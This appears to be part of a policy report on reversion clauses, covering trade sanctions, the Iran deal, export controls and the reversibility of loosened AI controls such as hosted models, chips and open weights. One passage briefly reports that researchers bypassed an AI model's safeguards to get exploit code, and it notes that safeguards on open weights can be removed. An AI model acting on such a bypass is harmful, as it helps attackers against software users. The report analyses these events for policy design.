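Economists who study cartels have found a reason to act on some alarms even when everyone believes they are false. The Bayes example leaves this reason out because it counts a false alarm as a pure loss.

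Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, consider firms that have agreed to restrict their output to keep prices high. Each firm can see the market price but not how much the others are selling, so it can't tell whether a low price is due to cheating or weak demand. The firms therefore follow a trigger strategy. If the price falls below a set level, they all compete for a fixed period and then restrict output again. When this works, nobody cheats, and only weak demand sets off these periods of competition. The firms know this but have to compete anyway, because cheating would become profitable if they excused low prices.

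If treaty members excuse every bad count that has an innocent explanation, exporters will make sure they always have one. Members may therefore have to punish some exporters who did not cheat. But the game-theory result behind this argument assumes that all the players see the same signal, care enough about future profits, and have no better way to find out who cheated. Treaty members can often send inspectors, so they have less need to punish the innocent.

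On the Bayes figures, requiring two alarms for reversion instead of one protects careful exporters and barely weakens deterrence. Suppose that an exporter saves *G* by neglecting its safeguards and loses *L* if the controls return. If one alarm is enough, neglect raises the chance of reversion in that quarter from 5% to 90%, so the exporter expects to lose more than it saves if 0.85*L* is greater than *G*. If two alarms are required, the chance rises from 0.25% to 81%, and 0.8075*L* must be greater than *G*. The loss has to be only about 5% larger to deter neglect, while a careful exporter suffers reversion one twentieth as often. Requiring two alarms is less attractive if the failures themselves are dangerous, because more of them don't trigger reversion.

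Later work on the same model favours narrow triggers. In a passage reproduced in *green porter model and aps1986* (2010), the economist David Pearce explains that punishing a wider range of signals more mildly is generally inefficient, because a wider range distinguishes less well between good and bad behaviour. Governments may find this hard to follow, because they are most reluctant to carry out the severest punishments. People may also forgive less readily than the theory assumes. In an experiment on cartels, *The Role of Information and Monitoring on Collusion* found that permanent price wars described behaviour better than temporary ones. Treaty members should therefore write down how an exporter gets back onto List B, and not count on goodwill.

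Downs and Rocke (1995), in *Optimal Imperfection?*, apply trigger strategies to treaties between governments that may come under pressure at home to break them. They use a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side gains by cheating but both do worse if both cheat than if neither does. A government that might be forced to break a treaty does not want a long punishment for doing so. According to Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, Downs and Rocke conclude that uncertainty about domestic politics leads to shorter punishments and therefore less cooperation.

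### Paying to break the rules for a while

Rosendorff and Milner's answer is an escape clause, which lets a country suspend its obligations for a time without breaking the treaty, provided it pays a price. Suppose the price is 20, and a government would leave a trade agreement rather than pay more than 50. If breaking the rules this year would gain it 10, it complies. If a sudden flood of imports raises the gain to 70, it pays 20, protects its industry for a while and then returns to the agreement. If the price were 60, it would leave for good, and if the price were 2, it would use the clause constantly and the agreement would achieve very little.

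With a suitable price, the two countries in the model do at least as well as they would without the clause. Each pays voluntarily because it wants the other's future cooperation, so the institution only has to check that they have paid. The model assumes that two identical countries trade one good, that political shocks are unpredictable and independent, and that each country tolerates the other's escapes because it may need one itself.

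The trade record broadly fits the prediction that governments use an escape clause less when using it is more burdensome. Governments used GATT's main escape clause, which entitled exporters to compensation or retaliation, only 150 times between 1950 and 1994. They used the less burdensome anti-dumping rules more than 2,000 times from 1970 onwards. It is less clear that uncertainty makes governments want flexibility. Biffi and Winkler (2026), in *Tightening or Loosening?*, find that governments negotiating preferential trade agreements under uncertainty seem to prioritize stricter commitments.

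An escape clause in a conditional downgrade could give an exporter a reason to admit that its safeguards are failing, because it could pay for three months in which to repair them and keep its place on List B. This would work well enough for a late report or an unpaid inspection fee. It is much less suitable when poison is missing, because the payment does not help people whom thieves poison in the meantime, and those people will never need to use the clause themselves.

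Rosendorff and Milner note that arms control treaties rarely let a party suspend its obligations temporarily, although some let it withdraw after giving notice. They suggest that domestic pressure is less of a problem for arms control than for trade. A simpler explanation may be that temporary breaches are more dangerous in arms control, because a country can recover from a year of extra tariffs on its steel but may not be able to undo what a rival gains from a year of building missiles.

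## Does the threat of reversion keep parties compliant, and what does it cost?

An exporter that could lose its market over one bad count has a good reason to keep paying its guards, but also a reason to put off building a second factory. Because the same threat creates both incentives, a drafter would like to find a way to keep exporters compliant without discouraging them from investing.

The first effect depends on how much difference compliance makes. Let *a* be the chance that controls return if a party keeps its promises, and *b* the chance if it breaks them. With *L* again the loss from reversion and *G* the gain from a breach, a self-interested party complies if

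(*b* − *a*) × *L* > *G*

With the rat-poison test, *a* was 5% and *b* was 90%. Governments don't literally do this calculation, but it helps explain why a threat can work for a few years and then stop working.

### Iran's record under the deal

The limits in the Iran nuclear deal took effect in January 2016, and the IAEA reported on them every quarter. In February 2018, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2018), Iran had 109.5 kg of low-enriched uranium against a limit of 202.8 kg. It had enriched nothing above 3.67%, and inspectors could visit its enrichment plants daily if they asked. Iran did exceed its limit of 130 tonnes of heavy water, which certain plutonium-producing reactors need, twice in 2016. Each excess was less than a tonne, and no government gave notice to restore the UN sanctions in response.

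The United States left the deal on 8 May 2018 and then reimposed its own sanctions. Iran stayed within the uranium limits for almost fourteen more months. In May 2018 the IAEA hinted that it would have liked quicker cooperation over site visits, but its inspectors had gained access to every place they needed to see. A year later Iran's uranium stock was still below the limit, according to figures reported by the Australian broadcaster SBS. The stock first exceeded the limit on 1 July 2019, by 2.2 kg (IAEA, 2019).

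| Date | Enriched uranium (limit 202.8 kg) | Highest enrichment (limit 3.67%) |
|---|---|---|
| February 2018 | 109.5 kg | Within the limit |
| May 2018 | 123.9 kg | Within the limit |
| May 2019 | 174.1 kg | Within the limit |
| 1 July 2019 | 205.0 kg | Within the limit |
| August 2019 | Above the limit | 4.5% |
| May 2025 | More than 9,200 kg | 60% |

Iran had said it would break the limits one by one in response to the American withdrawal, as Saudi Gazette's *Iran's enriched uranium stock grows well past deal cap* (2019) reported. The Iran Primer, a reference site on Iranian politics, considered the first breaches reversible and too small to bring Iran much closer to a bomb. The later breaches were much more serious. By May 2025 Iran had more than 400 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, and inspectors no longer knew how many centrifuges it was making, according to the IAEA (2025).

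The snapback clause does not by itself explain the years of compliance, since the Europeans could invoke it in July 2019 just as they could in June. The relief, however, had lost value since 2018. American sanctions had already taken away much of what Iran could lose, so *L* was smaller. Iran's president, Hassan Rouhani, more or less said this in May 2019. According to the Arms Control Association's *With Further Nuclear Moves, Iran Seeks to Leverage Promised Sanctions Relief*, he announced that Iran would no longer observe the limit on its stock, and would exceed the enrichment limit in 60 days unless the remaining parties delivered the promised relief.

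Iran's small steps could mean that the snapback clause still had some force, since a government that feared a European notice would have moved slowly. But a government that was bargaining for relief and wanted to be able to go back would have moved slowly too. Iran also had to worry about being bombed, and may have hoped for a different American president. Nobody can say how long it would have complied without a snapback clause, because no similar country got the same relief without one. I suspect that the relief was the main reason Iran complied, and that the threat to remove it mattered only while Iran was still getting a lot of it.

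### Cambodia's lost preferences

Under a scheme called Everything But Arms, the European Union lets the least developed countries export everything except weapons and ammunition duty-free. It can withdraw this treatment over serious and systematic violations of human rights. Garments were a large part of Cambodia's exports to the EU, and the industry employed at least 700,000 people, according to the German broadcaster DW. In 2017 the country's Supreme Court dissolved the main opposition party.

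The European Commission decided in February 2020 to withdraw part of Cambodia's trade preferences. Duties would return by default in August unless the European Parliament or the member governments objected. The withdrawal covered about a fifth of Cambodia's exports to the EU, worth some €1 billion a year, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2020).

Cambodia's government had six months to avoid the duties, but they returned on 12 August because it had failed to reverse its restrictions on democracy and other freedoms, The Cambodia Daily reported. In *Cambodia loses duty-free access to the EU market over human rights concerns* (2020), the European Commission offered to keep working with the country on reforms, but the reforms did not happen. In 2023 a court sentenced the opposition leader Kem Sokha to 27 years for treason, and the election authorities kept the largest remaining opposition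 party off the ballot.

This is not very surprising, because a real opposition might have removed the ruling party from power. *G* was therefore enormous, and a duty on shoes was small by comparison. The duties also fell largely on factory owners and workers, who had no say in whether the government prosecuted its opponents.

When a threat to withdraw trade preferences works, the government gives way and the EU has no reason to withdraw them. A list of withdrawn preferences therefore includes only the threats that failed, so Cambodia's case doesn't prove that such threats never work. Calculating the success rate would also require counting the governments that backed down before the EU acted.

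### China's yearly renewal

The best evidence on what the threat of reversion costs comes from a threatened increase in US tariffs on Chinese goods that never happened. In 1980 the United States began to charge Chinese goods the same low tariffs as most other countries' goods, but the president had to renew this treatment every year, and Congress could overturn the renewal. Without renewal, Chinese goods would have faced tariffs dating from the Smoot-Hawley Act of 1930. Pierce and Schott (2016), in *The Surprisingly Swift Decline of US Manufacturing Employment*, put these at 37% on average in 1999, compared with the 4% that importers actually paid. The threatened rate for toys was 70%.

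After the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989, the House of Representatives voted every year from 1990 to 2001 on whether to revoke the low tariffs on Chinese goods. It voted to revoke them three times, but the Senate blocked the change each time. Companies objected to the arrangement, and one toy company's chief executive told a Senate committee in 1996 that "Conditionality means uncertainty". Congress agreed to make the low tariffs permanent once China joined the World Trade Organization, which it did in December 2001. Because the tariffs barely changed, economists could study the effect of removing the threat alone.

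Suppose a Chinese toymaker can spend 120 on an export line that will earn 30 a year for five years, or 150 in all, if the low tariff lasts. If there is a 13% chance after each year that the high tariff returns and ends the trade for good, the line will earn only about 116 on average, and the toymaker won't build it. Even if Congress then renews the low tariff every year, the investment is still lost, and the only sign of the harm is that the line was never built. A line that should earn slightly more than it costs may not be worth building yet either, because the firm can wait to see how the next vote goes.

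The 13% estimate comes from *Policy Uncertainty, Trade, and Welfare* (Handley and Limão, 2017), which compares the growth of Chinese exports to the United States between 2000 and 2005 across 3,211 kinds of product. For each kind, the paper estimates the share of profits an exporter would have lost if the old tariffs had returned. An exporter would have lost about half its profits on a product whose tariff rose from 4% to 31%. If the threat had been holding trade back, exports of the products with the largest potential losses should have grown fastest once it was gone.

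By 2005, exports of the two thirds of products with the most to lose had risen about 20% relative to the rest. The pattern appeared only in industries where starting to export seemed to involve a large upfront cost, as the toymaker example would suggest. It did not appear in Chinese exports to Europe and Japan, or in American imports from Taiwan, which had never faced the yearly vote. Handley and Limão then fitted a model of firms' decisions to the data. It implies that removing the threat raised Chinese exports to the United States by about 38%, over a third of their growth in those years. American consumers gained as much as they would have from a permanent tariff cut of 13 percentage points.

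Most of that gain in exports (71%) came from removing the risk of a sudden tariff increase, and the rest from a lower expected tariff. An agreement that lowered the average tariff but left the same risk in place would therefore have missed most of the gain.

Pierce and Schott used the same gap between the two tariffs to study American factory employment by industry from 1990 to 2007, with census records that cover virtually every private employer. After the threat ended, employment fell by about a further 8% in an industry three quarters of the way up the ranking of tariff gaps, compared with one a quarter of the way up. In the European Union, which had given China secure low tariffs in 1980, industries with a large gap in American tariffs did no worse than others. In the seven months after Congress passed the bill, more than eighty corporations announced plans to move production to China.

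The effect that importers and toymakers saw as a drawback kept many American factory workers in their jobs. Whether discouraging investment counts against a reversion clause therefore depends on who would have invested and what they would have done with the money.

### Was it really the yearly vote?

The products whose tariffs would have risen most if the old rates had returned were also those whose tariffs had fallen furthest in 1980. In *Trade-Policy Dynamics*, Alessandria, Khan and colleagues (2021) argue that this overlap mixes the delayed effect of the 1980 cuts with the effect of Congress's action. They find that trade can take twenty years to complete 90% of its adjustment to a tariff cut, so exports of these products would have kept growing around 2001 even if Congress had not acted.

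Their model uses trade figures from before the 1980 tariff cut onward to separate the effects of slow adjustment from those of fear of reversal. The estimated yearly chance of losing the low tariffs was 81% in 1981. It fell quickly from 1986, rose for a while after Tiananmen, and was 5 to 10% by the late 1990s. China's entry to the World Trade Organization then lowered it by less than two percentage points. At 5 to 10%, the toymaker would expect to earn between 123 and 136 and would build its line without waiting for Congress to act, unless it preferred to see another vote first.

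The published version of the study, *Trade Policy Dynamics* (2025), also disputes the effect on jobs, finding that the exposed industries had been losing workers steadily since 1980 and that the losses did not speed up around 2001. Pierce and Schott had found no significant relationship between the tariff gap and employment until after 2001. These results are hard to reconcile. The data since 1980 support the critics, but the European and Taiwanese comparisons count against the view that the vote hardly mattered.

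Both sides agree that fear of reversal holds back trade, and disagree mostly about when the fear wore off. If Alessandria and colleagues are right, it was worst in the first few years, when it cut trade growth by more than half. In their model, trade had made only a third of its adjustment by 1985 with uncertainty, and about 90% without it. In their account, firms then gradually came to trust the arrangement, even though it still legally had to be renewed every summer. That would be fairly good news for conditional downgrades, because parties could come to trust them as they lasted. It would also mean that the threat of reversion is weakest at the start, when parties have built little they could lose.

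China's exporters were in an unusually bad position, though, because they could not influence the vote and Congress could decide it on any grounds. A clause that depends on a published count of locked-up poison should worry investors less, at least if they can influence the count.

### Why firms stayed out of Iran

After the UN and EU sanctions on Iran ended in January 2016, most large Western banks still kept away. That May, HSBC's chief legal officer wrote that the bank would take no new Iranian business, although the American secretary of state had been encouraging European banks to consider it. The United States still barred its own banks from dealing with Iran.

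These banks might have feared UN snapback or American penalties. The events of 2018 nearly isolate the effect of American penalties, because American sanctions returned that year and UN sanctions did not. The French oil company Total signed a large gas contract with Iran in 2017 and gave it up in 2018. The EU extended a law that forbids European firms to obey certain American sanctions, but many firms left anyway.

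The UN sanctions returned in 2025. Crowell & Moring's *Impending Deadline for UN Action on Iran* (2025), a law firm's note to its clients, predicted that this would have little effect on businesses that already avoided Iran, and pointed out that American sanctions were stricter. Fear of American sanctions therefore probably kept more firms out of Iran than fear of the UN clause did. This is an inference from timing, and some banks must have had both risks in mind, or did not want to check who owned their Iranian customers.

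The banks' absence also weakened the deterrent. Each firm that stayed away made the relief worth less to Iran, so Iran had less to lose by breaking the deal. A threat of reversion tends to weaken itself in this way, because it discourages the business that gives the other party a reason to comply.

### When reversion will come anyway

Suppose an exporter would lose 100 from reversion and could save 20 by neglecting its safeguards. If the chance of reversion is 5% when it complies and 90% when it doesn't, neglect raises its expected loss by 85, so it complies. Now suppose a hostile government is looking for an excuse to revert and will probably find one, so the chance is 80% even if the exporter does everything right. Neglect then adds only ten percentage points to the risk and raises the expected loss by 10, which is less than the 20 saved, so the exporter neglects its safeguards.

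The exporter is now far more likely to lose its market, which makes it less likely to comply. A government that wants to sound tough can easily cause this by repeatedly hinting that the controls are coming back. Those hints raise both *a* and *b*, but deterrence depends only on the difference between them.

American sanctions on Iran came close to this case in 2018. They returned while the IAEA was reporting that Iran was within its limits, so further compliance could not protect Iran from them. Iran still had reasons to comply for a while, including the remaining European and UN relief, but it had lost the largest one. The United States did not use the snapback clause to reimpose its sanctions. A party deciding whether to comply, like a bank deciding whether to lend, has to consider every way the controls could return, so a carefully written clause won't reassure either of them if one powerful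 member can reimpose the controls by itself.

### Softer ways to restore controls

One remedy is graduated reversion, in which a breach brings back some of the controls first and the rest only if it continues. The EU did something like this to Cambodia when it spared all emerging industries, more valuable garments and certain shoes. Governments may be more willing to take a small step than to bring back every control at once. Suppose full reversion would cost an exporter 100, but governments thought it so drastic that they used it for only one minor breach in ten. The exporter would expect to lose 10 per minor breach. If governments instead used a first step costing 20 for nine minor breaches in ten, the exporter would expect to lose 18.

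Under the UN clause on Iran, governments could respond to a breach as small as an extra tonne of heavy water only by restoring every sanction, and they could do that only once. This may partly explain why the Europeans did not give notice until six years after the first uranium breach.

Graduated reversion weakens deterrence against serious breaches. If governments would have restored all controls in nine cases out of ten, starting with the small step cuts the expected loss from 90 to 18. A clause can address this by allowing full reversion at once when the breach is grave enough. A party that breaks the rules in small steps, as Iran did, and stops just short of the next penalty is harder to deal with. Some governments will also decide that they can tolerate the first step, as Cambodia's apparently did.

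Another remedy is to protect existing contracts. If the toymaker's line were exempt from reversion for five years, it would be sure to earn 150 and the firm would build it. But protection would also weaken the threat of reversion. If a country's exporters all had five-year contracts, with a fifth expiring each year, they would still have four fifths of their trade a year after reversion. Their government might well expect the dispute to end before they felt much of the loss. Exporters would also hurry to sign long contracts as soon as a breach looked likely, so the protection should cover only contracts signed before the first alarm. Where the existing trade is the danger, as with a poison that thieves are stealing, protecting it would defeat the purpose of the clause.

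The clause can also state how a party can get the controls lifted again. Without that prospect, a party has no further reason to comply once the controls have returned. The Commission told Cambodia that it could regain its preferences by taking "the necessary measures", according to WorldECR's *Commission ‘partially withdraws’ Cambodia’s preferential access to the EU market*. The requirements are more definite for a country that has had foot-and-mouth disease, which has a fixed waiting period and a known list of evidence to provide. Being able to get the controls lifted also helps investors, because they lose a few months' trade after a false alarm rather than the whole factory.

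The drawback of a guaranteed return to looser controls is that an exporter loses less from a breach. If the stricter controls cost it 10 a month and always end after three months, it loses only 30, and it may decide that neglecting its safeguards is worth that much. One answer is to lengthen the wait after each failure, perhaps to three months after the first and two years after the second. An exporter that had one accident would then recover fairly quickly, while one that kept having them would spend most of its time on List A.

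## Which loosened AI controls can be restored, and which cannot?

Restoring a control on AI can take back nearly all or almost none of what people gained under the looser rules, depending on what they received. People who use a hosted model access it over the internet on the developer's servers and never hold a copy. A company that buys AI chips has the hardware, and anyone who downloads open weights, the published numerical parameters of a trained model, has the model itself.

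The table ranks the main kinds of loosening from the easiest to reverse to the hardest.

| What the looser rules allow | What someone can withdraw | How fast | What users keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of a hosted model | All further use | Hours | Answers and code they already have |
| Renting AI chips in a data centre | Further computing time | Hours in principle, 90 days under a 2026 US rule | Models they have trained and copied out |
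| Buying AI chips or chipmaking machines | Future deliveries | Days to months | The hardware |
| Publishing research | Almost nothing | Not applicable | The ideas |
| Publishing open weights | Official downloads, and hosting by willing companies | Days | Every copy |

### Models on the developer's servers

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of safeguards than it had used before. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), one half of the standard makes the model harder to use for catastrophic harm and the other protects its weights from theft. The first half relies partly on classifiers, smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests and answers as they occur. Anthropic lets some users use models without these classifiers.

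Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Opus 4 without having established that the model needed it. It called this a "precautionary and provisional action", as quoted in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. Its policy at the time required the stricter standard for any model that reached a set level of capability, and for any model it had not yet shown to be far enough below that level. To return Opus 4 to the lighter standard, Anthropic would have had to show that the model was far enough below. Missing evidence kept the strict rules in place, as a missing count would in a well-drafted poisons treaty. But Anthropic wrote the policy and judged the evidence itself, so no outsider could enforce this suspensive condition.

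If Anthropic had switched off the ASL-3 classifiers, it could have switched them on again the same day. Relaxing ASL-3's security measures would have been riskier, because a developer can't recall stolen weights any more than published ones. Once someone else has a copy, restricting hosted access no longer restores control of the model. Anthropic designed ASL-3 security to withstand sophisticated attackers who don't work for a state, but state attackers are among the most likely to steal weights.

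Developers can also loosen controls for only some users. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners in June 2026 at the US government's request. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it would also divide access to the cyber capabilities of its newer GPT-6 Astra. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and a small group of testers gets the full capabilities. With tiers like these, a developer that finds a fault can close one tier and leave the others running.

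Closing access to a model does not take back what people have already got from it. Someone who used it to find a flaw in a bank's software still knows where the flaw is, and a competitor may have trained its own model on the answers, a practice called distillation.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June 2026. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity. On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either version, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

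The US government's order to suspend access to Fable 5 arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. Willison (2026), in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published the log of a script that sent Fable 5 a short message about once a minute. His script stopped getting replies at 9:59 p.m., so withdrawing a commercial product from at least one customer took less than five hours.

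Officials acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers had got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, gave a different reason in his letter. He wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The two explanations are compatible, because the Amazon report explains the timing, while the risk of military use gave Lutnick a legal ground under one of the two provisions he invoked.

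The bypass was probably not dangerous. Anthropic tested several weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, and found that all of them could write the same demonstration code. Anthropic wanted its product back, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives also signed a letter calling the threat overstated, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a law firm's analysis. If they were right, the order removed a capability that people could still get elsewhere. Suspending access before checking the evidence may still have been reasonable, but the check took about two weeks, and every customer in the world went without access during that time.

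Access came back in stages. On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, but reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The list had over 100 American companies and agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). The department lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also refused harmless coding requests more often.

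Lutnick's letter of 30 June lists three commitments by Anthropic: to look for and deal with security risks, to work with the government on protocols for present and future models, and to report malicious activity. The department may reimpose the controls if Anthropic breaks these commitments or "should circumstances change". Fable 5's return is therefore a conditional downgrade with discretionary reversion, though loosely drafted. Spencer Fane points out that the letter has no criteria for reimposing controls and no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal, and that the detailed commitments are undisclosed. Because circumstances always change, Anthropic could keep every commitment and still lose its access to foreign users. The order of 12 June was not a reversion, because no earlier decision had conditionally loosened controls.

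The government's power to do this is also uncertain. In opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department advised companies that letting foreigners use software remotely was not an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that one of Anthropic's customers has sued and that a bill in Congress would give the department authority over remote access, which suggests that some legislators think it has none. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026). Skipping that review, in which other agencies might have objected, accounts for some of the speed that makes hosted access look so reversible. Some European lawmakers called the American power a "kill switch", and they have a point, because a government whose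 citizens use a model hosted abroad cannot keep it running or turn it back on.

### Chips and the machines that make them

Export controls on hardware work more slowly. In October 2022 the United States began requiring licences for much of the equipment that chip factories in China need. It gave a waiver to Samsung and SK hynix, two South Korean companies with factories there, and in 2023 it made the arrangement more permanent by updating their entries on a list of "validated end-users", according to Export Compliance Daily (2025). Suppliers can send approved equipment to a factory on this list without a licence for each shipment.

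At the end of August 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control agency, announced that it would remove three factories from the programme, two belonging to these companies and a third that SK hynix had recently bought from Intel. *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025) attributes the decision to a committee of officials from several departments and mentions no breach by the factories. The agency called the programme a loophole. The new administration used its discretion to reverse a policy it disliked, and better records would probably not have saved the factories' status.

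The change took effect four months later, on 31 December, and affected only what the factories received from then on, so they kept the machines they already had. The agency expected about 1,000 more licence applications a year and estimated that each would take half an hour to submit. The half hour doesn't include the wait for an answer, which presumably matters more to a factory with a broken machine.

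American rules on selling AI chips to China, by contrast, have become looser. In December 2025 President Trump announced that the government would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chip in exchange for a 25% fee, according to a law firm's note on JD Supra. Officials had previously presumed that they would refuse applications to export the chip to China. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), they now consider each application on its merits if the exporter certifies that it meets a list of conditions.

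The conditions include a cap on performance and a requirement that an independent American laboratory test each shipment, though it may test only a sample. The exports must not cause delays for American customers. Total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States, so a company that has supplied 400,000 chips at home can send at most 200,000. The buyer must screen its own customers so that prohibited users can't rent the chips remotely.

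Nearly all of these are suspensive conditions, which the exporter has to satisfy before the chips leave the country. Customer screening has to continue afterwards. If a buyer neglects it, the agency can refuse the next licence, but chips already delivered will keep working in China, much as the ivory stayed in Japan after the 1999 sale. The only real way to reverse the H200 rule's loosening is therefore to stop later sales. The 25% fee may make even that less likely, since the government would lose revenue.

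In November 2026 the agency extended its controls to rented chips. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will provide companies headquartered in China or certain other countries with more than a set amount of computing power. That limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

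Two features of this rule resemble the self-executing clauses for nuclear material. First, a data centre that later begins to serve such companies must get a licence, without any official having to find a breach, as Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026) explains. Second, if a centre refuses to say who its customers are, the supplier must assume that they include such companies, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), so the centre can't avoid the licence requirement by withholding the evidence.

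Data centres that already serve these companies have 90 days to get a licence. The Vanguard USA reports that those without one face restrictions on future exports, so enforcement again depends on restricting later supply. But a data centre's customers don't own its chips, and an operator that wants to keep buying from Nvidia can cut them off without moving any hardware. A government that may want to restore a control should therefore prefer letting companies rent chips to letting them buy chips.

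### Research and open weights

Retracting a paper or deleting it from a website does not make its readers forget what it said. Research controls work almost entirely by delaying publication. Software companies have long used such delays, asking anyone who finds a flaw to keep it secret until the company has written a patch.

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) draws on earlier work on when publishing AI research helps attackers more than defenders. That depends partly on whether attackers would have learned the same thing anyway and whether defenders can understand the research and put a fix in place. A government can still slow the use of a published paper, because turning it into a working system takes skill, data and a good deal of computing power.

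Open weights are harder to control because existing copies will keep running even if the developer takes down its download page and cloud companies stop offering the model. Users can also remove the safeguards, and the developer won't know.

Developers sometimes wait between announcing a model and publishing its weights, and can still change their minds during that time. OpenAI published the largest version of GPT-2, an early language model, 264 days after announcing it. Moonshot made Kimi K3 available on its servers when it announced the model on 16 July 2026, and published the weights eleven days later. Once the weights are published, the main thing a government can restrict is the hardware. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for running Kimi K3, which is more than most people can get, but the smaller version of OpenAI's gpt-oss needs only 16 gigabytes of memory.

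### How long a restored control can matter

Withdrawing a hosted model keeps its capabilities from people only until they can get them elsewhere. According to Commey, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that the leading open models were about as good at cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The institute had estimated a gap of six to ten months from its tests between January and September 2025.

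If a developer withdraws a closed model three months after release because a safeguard has failed, the withdrawal keeps that capability out of general circulation for one to four months, since open models of similar ability will appear four to seven months after the release. A withdrawal in the eighth month would come too late. Officials suspended Fable 5 three days after its release, when almost all of the gap between closed and open models remained. But if Anthropic's tests were right, there was no gap left for the particular task in the Amazon report.

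The substitute may also be cheaper. The institute estimated the cost of one long simulated attack at about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the open model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. These figures use advertised prices and cover only the model, not other costs such as the attacker's time.

The limit of four to seven months is rough because it covers one field, and the evidence on longer attacks comes from a handful of simulated networks. It also measures the time between releases, but a state might steal a closed model within weeks, and a small hospital might take years to use an open one. The gap would probably be longer if an international agreement also covered the developers of open models. If those developers stay outside it, restoring controls on closed models will gain a few months at most, which may still be enough to patch the most important systems.

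### What reversibility is worth

Suppose that a downgrade brings a benefit of 10 and that the defence it relies on has a 20% chance of failing. If the members can withdraw access when it fails, the failure costs 15. If they can't, it costs 100. The expected values are

With withdrawal: 10 − 0.20 × 15 = +7

Without withdrawal: 10 − 0.20 × 100 = −10

If the release can be withdrawn, the downgrade is worthwhile as long as the chance of failure is below 67%, compared with 10% if it can't. Between those two figures, the same capability with the same defence is worth releasing only in a form that can be withdrawn.

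The advantage shrinks if withdrawing access prevents less harm. If open models are about to catch up, so that withdrawal avoids only half of the extra 85 units of harm, a failure causes 57.5 units and the downgrade has a value of −1.5. Theft of the weights also reduces the advantage. If thieves have copied them in one failure out of ten, the average failure causes 23.5 units of harm instead of 15, and the downgrade's value falls from +7 to +5.3.

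Starting with reversible access also lets the members learn before they do anything permanent. If two years of hosted use without a failure persuaded them that the chance was only 5%, publishing the weights would be worth 10 − 5 = +5. They should draw that conclusion cautiously, though, because hosted use doesn't show what happens when people remove the safeguards.

These sums use the same benefit, 10, for both forms of release. Supporters of open weights would not accept that, because people can adapt an open model, run it on private data and keep using it whatever its developer or a foreign government decides. Publication would need a benefit of 27 to match the +7 from hosted access. Whether the benefit could be that high depends largely on how much publication would help defenders.

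### Does withholding a model hurt defenders?

Commey argues that withholding a model delays only those who have no other way to get something similar. A spy agency can steal the weights or build its own model, but the volunteers who maintain widely used software probably can't. Withholding may therefore delay the volunteers more than the agency.

Commey's model compares four policies: controlled access, early access for chosen defenders followed by publication, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with almost no safeguards. Sophisticated attackers can remove the safeguards from open weights. The safeguards often deter opportunistic attackers, who use whatever is easy to get, and are a mild nuisance to scattered defenders.

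If the developer withholds the model, sophisticated attackers and defenders look for substitutes. Each group has a constant rate λ of finding one, so its average wait is 1/λ years, and

P(substitute within *t* years) = 1 − e^(−λ*t*)

In the baseline, λ is 0.95 for the attackers and 0.70 for the defenders, so their average waits for a substitute are about 1.05 and 1.43 years. After one year of withholding, the attackers have a 61% chance of having a substitute and the defenders 50%. Publishing the model at the start would have given it to both groups for certain, raising the attackers' chance of having the capability by 39 percentage points and the defenders' by 50. Withholding gives sophisticated attackers more time with the capability than defenders whenever the attackers find substitutes faster, even if later years count for less.

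Publishing may still be the wrong choice for the developer, because opportunistic attackers have almost no chance of finding a substitute and publication would give them nearly the whole capability. The case for publication gets stronger the faster sophisticated attackers find substitutes, and above some rate it may be better than controlled access. That rate is lower if many independent defenders can achieve things that a few chosen ones can't. But if opportunistic misuse or irreversible losses are large enough, controlled access is better however fast sophisticated attackers find substitutes.

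Giving defenders a head start helps only if they have their protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the developer publishes. If defenders deploy at rate μ, attackers find substitutes at rate λ and the head start lasts τ years, the chance of success is

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

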